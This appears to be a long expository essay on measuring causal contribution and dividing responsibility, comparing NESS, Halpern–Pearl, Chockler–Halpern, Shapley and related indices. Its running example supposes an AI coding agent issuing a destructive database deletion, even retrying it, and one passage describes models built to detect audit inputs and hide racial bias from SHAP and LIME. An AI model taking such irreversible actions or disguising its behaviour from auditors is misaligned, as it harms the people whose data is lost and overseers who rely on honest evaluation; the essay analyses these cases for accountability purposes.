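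The way the weak version counts extra contributions is also questionable. The credentials score three because it counts {m, p} alone, {m, p} with the idle filter, and {m, p} with the careless approval. Braham and van Hees reply that these are distinct events, just as three people lifting a trunk while a child picks up twigs is a different event from the lifting alone. Including the child doesn't change the shares, because a factor that no set needs doubles everyone's contributions. The same isn't true of the filter and the approval, which together can replace the credentials.

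Adding a second idle filter to the deletion case raises the credentials' weak share from 3/10 to 7/19, or about 37%, although the operator did nothing different. It lowers their strong share from 1/5 to 1/6.

If the operator instead leaves a stray database password, the credentials and the password each make three weak contributions and the command makes thirteen, out of a total of 21. This second mistake slightly lowers the operator's combined share, from 3/10 to 6/21, or 2/7. On the strong version, it raises the share from 1/5 to 2/7. The strong version gives the more sensible result here, so the committee example alone can't settle which version to use.

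Braham and van Hees do not offer either set of shares as a measure of responsibility. In one of their examples, a junior officer orders the unlawful execution of a prisoner, and a senior officer who could have overruled the order stays silent. Each officer's causal share is 1/2, but Braham and van Hees consider the senior officer clearly more responsible.

### What does "sufficient" mean?

All these counts require knowing which sets were sufficient. Halpern objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient", and illustrates the problem with a case that Wright had discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it. David then shoots Pamela, killing her before the poison can take effect. The poison did not cause her death, but it seems to pass the test, because drinking the poisoned tea seems sufficient for death and drinking the tea without the poison would not have been.

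Wright replies that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela "was alive when the poison took effect". She was not, so the set that includes the poison was never complete. Halpern answers that the set is already sufficient without this condition. Once Pamela has drunk the tea, she ends up dead whether the poison kills her or she dies before it takes effect. Halpern also sees no obvious place to stop adding conditions. The set might need to include that Pamela was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

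Halpern and Wright seem to mean different things by "sufficient". Fumerton and Kress separate lawful sufficiency from causal sufficiency. One fact is lawfully sufficient for another if the laws of nature let us infer the second from the first. We can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't cause the height. Halpern's argument shows that we can infer Pamela's death from the poisoned tea. Wright (2011), in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation*, requires causal sufficiency, which means that the situation fulfills every condition of a causal law running from cause to effect. The poisoning doesn't meet this requirement, because poison can kill only a living person and Pamela was already dead. Likewise, if the reviewer had approved the command after the data was gone, we could infer from m, f and r that the data would be lost one way or another,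 but there would have been nothing left for the command to delete.

Fumerton and Kress think this reply risks circularity, because it explains causation through a special kind of sufficiency that we understand only if we already understand causation. The objection is serious for a philosopher who wants to say what causation is, but it matters less to someone investigating a failed computer system, who can test what the database does when an administrator sends a command. Beckers (2021), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, proposes that the equations of a structural model serve as Wright's causal laws. Each equation already has a direction, from the variables that determine a value to the value itself. Wright told Beckers that he was skeptical of such models, but Beckers thinks Wright was really objecting to the counterfactual definitions that usually come with them.

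A structural model also blocks a logical trick that Fumerton and Kress describe. Let N be a set of conditions that was sufficient for a house fire, and suppose that someone nearby is wearing a blue shirt. The statement "either nobody is wearing a blue shirt, or N occurred" is true because N occurred. This statement isn't sufficient for a fire by itself, but together with the blue shirt it implies N, and therefore the fire. The shirt is then a necessary element of a sufficient set. Halpern suggests admitting only facts that each give one variable one value, which excludes the either-or statement, so the shirt no longer qualifies.

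Fumerton and Kress also object that the test assumes a deterministic world, and equations do not remove this difficulty. Language models often generate words partly at random, so perhaps no set of conditions was enough to make the model issue the deletion command. Du and Chen avoid the problem where they can by fixing the model's weights and random seeds, so that a rerun repeats the original run exactly. For models they can't control in this way, they use statistics from repeated runs.

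### Beckers's repair

Halpern had already sketched a definition of sufficiency in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), and the resulting test agreed with the Halpern–Pearl definition on all the examples in Halpern and Pearl's paper. Beckers found a case where it fails, in which a trainee assassin is supposed to shoot a victim and a supervisor will shoot if the trainee does not. The trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots. The supervisor's shot is a but-for cause of the death, but not a cause on Halpern's 2008 definition.

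Beckers builds a replacement in four steps:

1. **Sufficiency.** A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows whatever values the model's other variables take.
2. **Direct NESS cause.** A factor directly causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual values that is sufficient for the outcome, and the rest of the set is not sufficient.
3. **NESS cause.** A factor causes an outcome if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other. The variables in the chain form a path.
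4. **Counterfactual NESS cause.** A factor must be a NESS cause along some path, and it must also make a difference. There has to be another value the factor could have had that would not have caused the same outcome along that path, or along a shorter path that uses only variables from it.

The first step is more demanding than a common engineering test. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats a set of obstacles as sufficient for a crash if the system still crashes when the other obstacles are removed. Beckers would require the crash to happen whether or not the other obstacles are present. The two requirements agree if adding an obstacle never prevents a crash. But a second obstacle might make a vehicle slow down in time to miss the first, in which case the first could be sufficient under the engineering test but not under Beckers's.

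The first step also requires the investigator to decide what the operator might have done instead, even though the test looks only at actual conditions. If the only alternative to administrator credentials was ordinary ones, {m, f, r} is sufficient, and all four factors are causes of the deletion. If the operator could also have given the agent read-only access, {m, f, r} is no longer sufficient, because read-only access would have saved the data. The filter and the approval are then no longer causes.

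*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023), which uses the definition as part of its account of moral responsibility, illustrates the later steps with two assassins. If their bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment, each shot is sufficient and both are causes. Suppose instead that Assassin 1 is slightly faster, and the victim collapses out of the way of Assassin 2's bullet. The model now has a variable for each hit, and Assassin 2's bullet hits only if Assassin 2 shoots and Assassin 1's bullet does not hit. A chain runs from Assassin 1's shot, through the first hit, to the death, but none runs from Assassin 2's shot because the second hit never happened. The case of Pamela's poisoned tea works the same way, so the third step is enough to resolve it.

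The fourth step rules out some causes that the plain NESS definition counts. Suppose that Assassin 1 does not shoot and Assassin 2 kills the victim. Because Assassin 1 did not shoot, the first bullet did not hit. Because it did not hit and Assassin 2 shot, the second bullet hit, and the victim died. Each link in this chain is a direct NESS cause of the next, so the plain NESS definition counts Assassin 1's failure to shoot as a cause of the death. But if Assassin 1 had shot, that would also have caused the death, along a shorter path that runs through the first hit alone and uses only variables from the longer path. Under the fourth step, not shooting therefore did not make the kind of difference required of a cause.

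The fourth step compares paths because a simpler rule gives the wrong result. In earlier work, Beckers and Joost Vennekens counted a factor as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have caused the outcome by any path. If the trainee shoots the victim as planned, his shot is not a cause under that rule, because holding his fire would have led the supervisor to kill the victim. Under the fourth step, his shot is a cause because it led to the death directly, while holding his fire would have led to it only through the supervisor.

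The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same answers for these assassins, so Beckers needs other examples to separate the two. One modifies the prisoner case, in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner with another gun. In the new version, C fires only because B did not. The prisoner would have survived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, but changing only one of these facts would not have saved him. A's loading is therefore part of a cause on the modified definition, but not on either NESS definition, because it could contribute only together with a shot from B, and B never fired. The example is persuasive if we agree that C's reason for firing does not affect what A's loading did.

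The other example comes from Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's book in the *BJPS Review of Books*. A gang leader orders the gang to join in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. Any one shot would have been enough. On the modified definition, only the leader is a cause, since without the leader nobody would have fired. On Beckers's definition, every member who fired is a cause. An AI agent that orders other agents to run a harmful command, and also runs it itself, would raise the same issue.

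### When the definitions agree

For many failures, the same factors count as causes under each of these definitions. Du and Chen proved that if adding a factor can never prevent the failure, the factors that pass the NESS test are exactly the members of the minimal preventing sets, which are the causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. In such cases, holding other variables at their actual values never helps to show that a factor mattered, because doing so can never prevent the failure.

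The filter, f, illustrates one half of the proof. It belongs to the minimal sufficient set {m, f, r}. No minimal sufficient set contains another, so every other one has a member outside {m, f, r}. Here the only other set is {m, p}, and that member is p. Removing f and p together breaks both sets, while removing p alone leaves {m, f, r} intact, so {p, f} is a preventing set that needs the filter. For the other half, each member of a minimal preventing set must be the only one that breaks some minimal sufficient set, since otherwise the preventing set would work without it. The member therefore belongs to that sufficient set and passes the NESS test.

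The theorem covers only which factors count as causes, so the credentials can score 1/2, 3/10 or 1/5 depending on the measure. It also requires factors that can change independently, and the gang's case doesn't meet this condition. Adding a shot never saves the victim, but removing the leader's order also removes everyone else's shots. The leader alone is therefore a minimal preventing set, although every shot passes the NESS test.

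Preemption violates the theorem's main condition, because adding Assassin 1's hit prevents Assassin 2's. Du and Chen's system therefore first checks which commands had effects that reached the outcome, and grades only those. If the reviewer had approved the deletion after the data was gone, this check would exclude the filter and the approval, leaving the command and the credentials with a share of 1/2 each under both the weak and the strong version.

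## Which measure should be used when they disagree?

If the four parties had to divide the cost of the deletion, they would want different formulas. Depending on the formula, the operator's share ranges from 1/5 to 1/3, and the reviewer's from 1/12 to 1/5. The table applies six measures to the same four factors. Its first three rows come from derivations in the two preceding sections.

| Measure | m | p | f | r | Question |
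|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern score | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How close was the factor to being decisive? |
| Weak NESS share | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | How many sufficient sets needed the factor, passengers allowed? |
| Holler's index (strong NESS share) | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | How many minimal sufficient sets contain the factor? |
| Deegan–Packel index | 5/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 | How many minimal sufficient sets contain it, if small sets give each member more credit? |
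| Shapley value | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | How often does the factor complete the failure, if factors arrive in random order? |
| Average over minimal preventing sets | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How large a part does the factor play in the possible repairs? |

The first row contains scores with no fixed total. The other rows contain shares that add up to 1.

### The last three rows

The Deegan–Packel index, a measure of voting power from 1978, gives every minimal sufficient set an equal share of the total and divides that share equally among the set's members. The deletion has two such sets, so each gets 1/2. Each member of {m, p} then gets 1/4, and each member of {m, f, r} gets 1/6. The command, m, is in both sets, so it gets 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

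The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is calculated by adding the factors one at a time in every possible order. Each factor's share is the fraction of orders in which it completes the first sufficient set. Four factors can be added in 24 orders. The credentials complete the first set if the command is already there but the filter and the approval are not both there. The command precedes the credentials in 12 orders, but in 6 of these the credentials come last, after the other three factors have already completed a set. That leaves 6 orders out of 24, or 3/12. The idle filter completes the first set only when the command and the approval come before it and the credentials after it, which happens in 2 orders. The approval also does so in 2 orders, and the command in the remaining 14.

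The weak NESS share, which is based on the Banzhaf value, counts the same events as the Shapley value but weights them differently. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to such indices, that the Banzhaf value weights all sets equally, while the Shapley value weights each set by the number of orders that produce it. In the full set of four factors, the command is the only one whose removal would prevent the failure. That set counts once toward the command's weak NESS share but accounts for 6 of the command's 14 orders.

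For the last row, we divide one unit equally among the members of each minimal preventing set, then average over the three sets. The command gets 1 from {m} and 0 from the other two sets, so its average is 1/3. The sets {p, f} and {p, r} give each member 1/2. The credentials, p, are in both, so their average is also 1/3.

Holler's index depends on which list of sets we start from. If we applied it to the preventing sets, the credentials would get 2/5 and the command only 1/5. The Shapley value is the same for either list, because if we remove the factors in the reverse of the order they arrived, the factor that completed the failure is also the one whose removal ends it.

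### A case where the ranking flips

In the deletion case, the measures disagree about which factors tie and how large the scores are, but no two of them rank a pair of factors in opposite orders. Larger cases can reverse the order. Suppose a failure has five factors and three minimal preventing sets: {a, b}, {a, c, d} and {c, d, e}. The smallest set containing b has two members and the smallest containing c has three, so the Chockler–Halpern scores are 1/2 for b and 1/3 for c. Averaging over all three sets ranks c above b, because c gets 1/3 from each of two sets, for an average of 2/9, while b gets 1/2 from only one, for an average of 1/6.

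The remaining measures don't resolve the disagreement. The minimal sufficient sets are {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, e}, {b, c} and {b, d}, so Holler's index and the Deegan–Packel index give b and c 1/5 each. The weak NESS share and the Shapley value both give b 1/4 and c 1/6.

### Should every cause count?

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, makes two arguments for changing the Chockler–Halpern score, one of which is that the score counts only an agent's smallest cause. The paper proposes a weighted average over all the causes instead. If each party makes one independent choice and every cause has the same weight, this average gives the last row of the table.

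They also argue that an agent's score shouldn't drop just because it would have made further mistakes. In their example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes the first. If the assassin would have passed up the second chance, the Chockler–Halpern score is 1. If the assassin would have used the second chance after missing the first, two actions have to change to save the victim, so the score drops to 1/2 even though this assassin is more determined to kill. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by not counting an agent's own additional changes, so the assassin scores 1 either way. The same problem would arise with a coding agent that would have tried the deletion again a minute later, because the developer could cite the model's persistence as a reason for a lower score.

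The researchers tested these ideas on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players holds cards numbered from 1 to N. In every round, a prize card is turned up, all the players play a card at once, and the team with the higher total wins the prize's value in points. Two players, the agents, followed fixed rules against opponents who played partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched for the plays that had caused them not to win.

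One five-card game shows how much depends on the formula. The prizes came up in descending order, everyone matched them, and the game ended 0–0. The search found 19 minimal combinations of changes that would have won it for the agents. The paper lists them all, so we can compute the scores:

| Formula | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average, each distinct cause counted once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
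| Average, all 19 combinations counted equally | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The first agent could have won the game just by opening with a different card. The second agent could also have won with a different opening, but only if one later card changed too, and in seven of the ten such combinations the second agent also played the later card. Ignoring an agent's own further mistakes would therefore raise the second agent's score from 0.50 to 1. The final row assigns more responsibility to the second agent largely because its opening card appears in so many combinations, but having several ways to avoid a mistake does not obviously make the mistake worse.

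Triantafyllou and colleagues used the full set of 250 games to test how much the scores depend on the definition of a cause. They argue that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition sometimes counts an action as a cause even though the circumstances in which the agent took it would not have arisen in the imagined alternative, and that it also allows causes with unnecessary parts. In the most affected games, correcting these faults changed the agents' scores by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. The Chockler–Halpern formula was the most sensitive to the first correction, but the second changed its scores in only one game. The experiment had no independent record of who was responsible, so it can show that the definition affects the scores but not which definition is right.

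### Measures that treat the failure as a game

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) had already objected to counting only the smallest cause. In one of its games, players 1 and 3 can together prevent the outcome, as can players 2 and 3. Counting only the smallest cause would give all three players a score of 1/2, although player 3 is indispensable. The Shapley value gives player 3 a share of 2/3 and each of the others 1/6.

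Baier and colleagues first find the groups that could have prevented the outcome, then use the Shapley value to divide the responsibility. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes these two steps for all three of their notions of responsibility, which differ in what "could have prevented" means. A group has forward responsibility if it could have guaranteed a different outcome from the start. It has strategic responsibility if, at some point in the actual course of events, it could have guaranteed a different outcome given what its members knew. It has causal responsibility if, regardless of what its members knew, it could have prevented the outcome had everyone else kept to their strategies. Baier and colleagues prove that causal responsibility is exactly the but-for test applied to groups.

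Their firing squad example shows how the measures differ. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. Each marksman has 1/10 of the forward responsibility and 1/10 of the strategic responsibility, but the one with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility.

Causal shares can also reflect one person's influence on another. For example, three accident victims each need a helper, and four bystanders arrive in turn, but only the first helps. If the other three would have refused whatever the others did, each has a share of 1/3. If instead the fourth would have helped if the third had, the third could have saved everyone by helping. The third then gets 2/3, while the second and fourth get 1/6 each.

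For the deletion, the groups are the three minimal preventing sets, so the parties' causal shares match the Shapley row. If the reviewer had approved the command after the data was gone, the causal shares and the Chockler–Halpern scores would also disagree about whether the reviewer was responsible at all. Halpern and Pearl's definition would clear the reviewer, as it clears Billy, whose rock arrived after Suzy's had broken the bottle. Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They argue that if two assassins shot at the same time, we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. This is a reasonable way to judge the assassins' conduct, but a poor way to determine what happened in the computer system, where the late approval had no effect.

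Real safeguards also fail some of the time even when people use them properly. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the Shapley approach to such cases. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes, so they crash. The first car would have managed to stop with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. To value a group of cars, Mu and Najib keep the choices of its members as they were and let the others do their best to avoid a crash. The probability of a crash is then 1 for both cars, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone and 0.12 for neither. The Shapley formula gives the first car

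½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

and the second 0.24. The car with the better chance of stopping bears more responsibility for not trying. The two shares add up to 0.88, because a crash would have had a probability of 0.12 even if both cars had braked, and nobody is responsible for that part.

This method can separate the vendor from the reviewer, who tie on all six measures in the table. Suppose a working filter stops nine destructive commands out of ten, an attentive reviewer stops only half, and the two fail independently. The shares become about 0.65 for the command, 0.20 for the credentials, 0.11 for the filter and 0.05 for the approval. The vendor's lapse gets a larger share than the reviewer's because it disabled the more reliable check.

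Mu and Najib also show how to compute stable strategies for agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they would bear. For these agents, a measure creates incentives as well as assigning responsibility, so flaws in the formula could change how they behave.

### Can a party lower its share by doing worse?

A party's share should not fall because it made another mistake, and ideally it should not rise because another party did. The next table shows the operator's total in two variations from the preceding sections, one that adds the vendor's second idle filter and one that adds the operator's stray database password.

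| Measure | Original case | Vendor's second filter off | Operator's stray password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern, scores added up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Weak NESS share | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Holler's index | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Deegan–Packel index | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Average over preventing sets | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The Shapley value and the weak NESS share fail both tests because they raise the operator's share when the vendor makes a mistake and lower it when the operator makes one. The Deegan–Packel index passes both tests, and so do the Chockler–Halpern scores if we add up the scores for the operator's acts.

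The Deegan–Packel index does less well on the committee in which member 1 can adopt a proposal alone and the other four can adopt it only if three of them agree. When everyone votes in favor, it gives all five members 1/5. The Shapley value gives member 1 3/5 and the others 1/10 each, which is much closer to the result Braham and van Hees wanted. They nevertheless reject the Shapley value because Shapley derived it partly from an additivity axiom, under which a player's value in two combined games is the sum of the player's values in each. They argue that combining two situations creates a new causal structure, and that there is no reason to expect contributions in the old ones to add up to contributions in the new one.

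### Agreement with the but-for test

The command is the deletion's only but-for cause, so it would be strange to rank anything above it. In failures where adding a factor never prevents the failure, five of the six measures never rank another factor above a but-for cause. The Chockler–Halpern score also identifies but-for causes, because only they score 1. A share of 7/12 doesn't show whether the failure would have happened without the factor. Naudot and colleagues find that among the indices they review, only the "counterfactual" one is guaranteed to match the effect of removing a single factor. That index is the but-for test written as a number, and it gives the command 1 and everything else 0.

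The exception is the average over preventing sets. With the second idle filter, the preventing sets are {m} and three pairs, each consisting of the credentials and one failed check. The command's average drops to 1/4 and the credentials' average rises to 3/8, although removing the credentials alone would not have saved the data. This is a serious fault in a measure of causal contribution. The average is easier to defend as a description of the possible repairs, since every repair that doesn't rely on the model includes the credentials.

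### Splitting and merging acts

Suppose one company had been both operator and vendor. If we add the Shapley values of its two lapses, it gets 4/12, or 1/3. If we instead treat the lapses as a single factor, the company and the developer each get 1/2, and the reviewer gets nothing. The reviewer's approval could make a difference only if the filter was off and the credentials were ordinary, and merging the two lapses rules that combination out.

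The Owen value, another index in Naudot and colleagues' guide, keeps the lapses separate but applies the Shapley method in two stages, first between groups and then within them. The company's 1/2 then divides into 1/3 for the credentials and 1/6 for the filter, and the reviewer, who had a share before those two lapses were grouped, still gets nothing. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, since each grouping defines a different game. Investigators should therefore settle the list of acts before anyone sees the scores.

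### The price of shares that add up to 1

A similar choice arises in explaining machine-learning models, where one output can have many minimal sufficient explanations and listing them all may overwhelm a user. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) combines them into one score per input feature. In its example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a good credit score, or has enough money in the bank. One applicant qualifies in all three ways. Holler's index gives all four features the same score because each appears in one explanation. The Deegan–Packel index rates credit score and bank balance twice as high as age and purpose, which fits Biradar and colleagues' view that a feature sufficient by itself matters more.

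Their third index, the "responsibility index", uses the Chockler–Halpern formula but applies it to minimal sufficient sets. For the deletion, it would give 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3, so the command would tie with the credentials. Readers of this literature therefore need to check which kind of set a degree of responsibility is based on.

Biradar and colleagues also prove that no way of combining the explanations can meet four demands at once:

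- A feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it, and never falls when it gains one.
- Renaming or reordering the features changes nothing.
- A feature in no explanation scores 0.
- The scores add up to 1.

If an output's only explanation is {a}, then a must score 1, and likewise for b if the only explanation is {b}. When an output has both explanations, each feature belongs to the same explanations as before, so each must still score 1, and the total is 2.

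If responsibility is divided into shares of a fixed total, one party's share can therefore change because of explanations that don't involve it. The operator's credentials get 1/4 on the Deegan–Packel index, but they would get only 1/6 if some other party had left the stray password. Biradar and colleagues let the total vary instead, so that a party's score depends only on the explanations that involve it. This works for explaining a model's output, but not for dividing a bill.

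The three indices were tested on models designed to hide bias from SHAP and LIME, two popular tools that estimate a feature's importance by altering inputs. One model predicted criminal risk from race for nearly all real defendants but switched to harmless features when it detected artificial inputs. SHAP ranked race first in 41.6% of cases, while each of the three indices did so in at least 86%. This result is good evidence for working from complete lists of explanations, but it doesn't favor one index over another. The responsibility index did have more trouble separating features. It ranked each of two decoy features first or tied for first in about 60% of cases, compared with about 15% for the other two indices.

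Other work confirms that the choice of measure can change an explanation. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) compared the Deegan–Packel index with related indices on a dataset about people's incomes. In one case, they all gave the same two most important features, but the Deegan–Packel index ranked marital status third, while the others ranked age third. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, start from minimal preventing sets instead and weight each one by the number of different changes to its features that would flip the output. In their example, the preventing sets are the three possible pairs of three features. Equal weights give each feature a share of 1/3. The pairs allow 1, 4 and 2 changes, so weighting by these counts gives shares of 5/14, 3/14 and 6/14.

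### Choosing a measure

On all six measures of responsibility for the deletion, nothing ranks above the command, and neither failed check ranks above the credentials. An investigator can report both conclusions without choosing a measure.

When the choice of measure matters, it should depend on what the measure is for. The Chockler–Halpern score suits a search for single points of failure, and the Chockler–Halpern method allows comparisons between different incidents, which Baier and colleagues say their own shares do not. Dividing a fixed sum requires shares. Among those, the Deegan–Packel index does best on the operator's two tests, so it suits this use unless the parties think that being able to cause the failure alone should count for more. The average over preventing sets suits a discussion of repairs. Whatever the use, the parties should agree on the formula before they compute it,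 since each can work out in advance which formula would cost it least.

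## Does one cause really contribute more than another?

The six measures score the operator's credentials at 1/5, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 or 1/2. Perhaps none of these numbers is wrong, because there may be no single quantity that all six measures estimate. Philosophers disagree about whether one cause of a particular event can contribute more to it than another. Someone can accept that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity across a whole population, and still doubt that the credentials were more of a cause of one deletion than the idle filter was.

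### Three people and a lake

In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue that causation does not come in degrees. They mainly target the argument that, because we reasonably hold people responsible to different degrees, their actions must be causes to different degrees. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, for example, suggests that the law need only draw a line for liability somewhere on the scale of causal contribution. The philosopher Sara Bernstein has called a theory of such degrees essential for understanding how causation bears on moral responsibility, but in the same work also surveys reasons to doubt that metaphysics can supply one.

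Baron and colleagues test the argument on an example from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. X, Y and Z each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. None of X's liquid evaporates, all of Y's does, and all but one drop of Z's does. Y therefore causes no pollution. X and Z both cause some, but X seems more culpable than Z. If causation is all or nothing, something other than degree of causation must explain why X seems more culpable.

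They answer that X caused more pollution. Ten litres and a single drop are different amounts of harm, so culpability can depend on how much harm each person caused, without either being "more of a cause" of the same harm. Some philosophers would reject the puzzle because they think blame depends only on what is internal to a person. X and Z did the same thing, and only the evaporation was different.

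Many harms can't be divided like this. If two people cause a death, neither caused more of it. Baron and colleagues say we can then compare something else, such as how negligent each person was. They imagine two company directors whose actions lead to bankruptcy. One loses a million dollars through mild negligence, and the other loses a hundred thousand through gross negligence. Anyone who thinks the second director is more liable can cite the greater negligence as the reason. Degrees of causation would not obviously support that view, since the first director lost the company far more money.

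They call their general strategy "cutting out the middleman". Anyone who believes that one factor was more of a cause than another has to explain why. Perhaps the first factor raised the probability of the outcome more, or came closer to being necessary. Whatever the explanation, we can use it directly to justify the difference in responsibility.

The lake solution doesn't work for the deleted database, because all the data was lost at once and no party deleted a particular third of it. But the general strategy still works, because an investigator can report that the command was decisive as things stood and that the credentials would have been decisive after one repair. Both statements are true, and both could affect how we judge the parties. Adding that the command "contributed more" gives the reader no further information about what happened.

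Baron and colleagues admit that this strategy could remove too much. If causation is a matter of what would have happened otherwise, we could use the same reasoning to stop talking about causes altogether. They therefore need a separate argument against degrees of causation, and they rely on the fact that different measures give conflicting results.

### Is disagreement a reason to give up?

Suppose three people write a paper. A had the idea but did almost no work. B spent the most hours on it, mainly on chores that anyone could have done, and C wrote most of the words. Baron and colleagues think the question of who contributed most has no sensible answer. The others may owe A the most gratitude for the idea and also expect A to do the next round of revisions, having done so little of the work. A single score for each author would hide these reasons.

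Sartorio had already described a more precise conflict, using two cases. In one, your bullet kills a victim only with the help of a falling boulder, so it is necessary for the death but not sufficient. In the other, you and many other people shoot the victim at the same moment, and any one bullet would have been enough, so yours is sufficient but not necessary. You contributed more in the first case if contribution means being close to necessary, and more in the second if it means being close to sufficient. Sartorio has no clear intuition about which is right, and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion.

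The factors in the deletion rank differently under the same two standards. The Chockler–Halpern score measures how close a factor is to being necessary. To measure how close it is to being sufficient, we can use the "responsibility index" of Biradar and colleagues, which applies the same formula to minimal sufficient sets. The command scores higher than the credentials and the filter on necessity, where those two tie. On sufficiency, the command and the credentials tie, and the filter scores lower.

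Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, thinks Sartorio gives up on degrees of causation too early. Utilitarianism and Kant's categorical imperative sometimes conflict about whether an action is right, but hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. Theories of causation also conflict about which factors are causes in overdetermined cases, and philosophers still believe in causes.

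This is a good reply to anyone who argues from disagreement alone, but a less convincing defense of the measures, because utilitarians and Kantians give rival answers to the same question, while the measures mostly answer different questions. For example, learning that the credentials belong to one of the two minimal sufficient sets gives no reason to doubt that they would have been decisive after one repair.

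Demirtas also argues that giving up degrees of causation would lose us too much. Historians debate whether nationalism or militarism was more of a cause of the First World War. A city that wants fewer accidents needs to know whether bad roads or bad driving contributes more. Someone might explain each comparison without degrees of causation, but Demirtas expects the explanations to differ and prefers one principle that covers them all. Baron and colleagues would presumably accept the differences, since the co-authors' example is meant to show that people want different things from such comparisons.

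### Must culpability follow contribution?

Someone who thinks causal contribution comes in degrees doesn't have to accept that responsibility is proportionate to it. Demirtas discusses ten teenagers who push a boulder off a trapped climber. All ten are needed and all push as hard as they can, but one is slightly stronger than the rest. If the strongest contributed more, and praise is proportionate to contribution, then the strongest deserves more praise, which many people would find unfair.

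Demirtas offers several responses to this objection. We could say that the strongest does deserve more praise, or use a measure on which all ten contributed equally, such as the Chockler–Halpern score, which gives each of them 1. Or we could keep degrees of causation and deny that praise is proportionate to them. The last option answers the objection, but it also removes the main reason Moore and others had for wanting degrees of causation.

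Kaiserman's middle position in *Causal Contribution* (2016) is that causation itself has no degrees, but when several events cause an outcome together, some can contribute more to causing it than others. Baron and colleagues explain this with an analogy. If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounds it more than Bob does, but she may contribute more to the surrounding. Kaiserman measures causal contributions with probabilities.

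This view is easiest to apply when there is only one group of causes. The deletion has two minimal sufficient sets, {m, p} and {m, f, r}, so there seem to be two causings, and the command is part of both. Even if we knew how much the command contributed to each, we would still need a rule for combining the two amounts. Braham and van Hees use a different rule from the Deegan–Packel index. Kaiserman's distinction therefore explains what a contribution might be, but not which rule to use.

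### Combining the measures

Baron and colleagues argue that the measures can't be combined into one overall ranking. They use a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections, treating each measure as a voter who ranks the factors. The theorem sets four conditions for a method of combining the rankings. The method must produce a complete ranking whatever the separate rankings are. If every measure puts one factor above another, the combined ranking must too. The order of two factors must not depend on how either compares with a third, and no single measure may always decide the result. Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions when there are at least three things to rank.

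The theorem allows a partial ranking, which compares two factors only when the measures do not conflict about them. For the deletion, this ranking puts the command first, the credentials second, and the filter and approval tied for last. In the earlier example with five factors, it does not compare b and c, because the measures disagree about their order. Baron and colleagues object that a ranking with gaps cannot be used to allocate responsibility. It would be no use to an insurer who has to divide a bill, but it could be enough for an investigator who only wants to report what is clear.

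Another way around the theorem is to use each measure's scores as well as its ranking of the factors, since the theorem assumes that we know only the rankings. We can then average the scores, and the average meets all four conditions. But we would have to decide how much weight each measure gets, and whether a Chockler–Halpern score of 1/2 is comparable to a Shapley share of 1/4. The facts of the deletion don't settle either question, so the problem of choosing a measure becomes a problem of choosing weights.

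In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) reply that degrees of causation can be useful without being unique. Nutrition researchers score diets in different ways and still agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease. Scientists also need some way to select among causes. One well-known map of obesity has 108 contributing factors, connected by about 300 links. It is hard to understand why obesity rose in a particular place without knowing which factors matter most.

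Illari and colleagues agree with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility, and that events have several graded features worth knowing about. The two groups disagree mostly about whether to call these features degrees of causation. In an accident report, stating which feature each number measures matters more than what the features are called.

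### How people assign blame in teams

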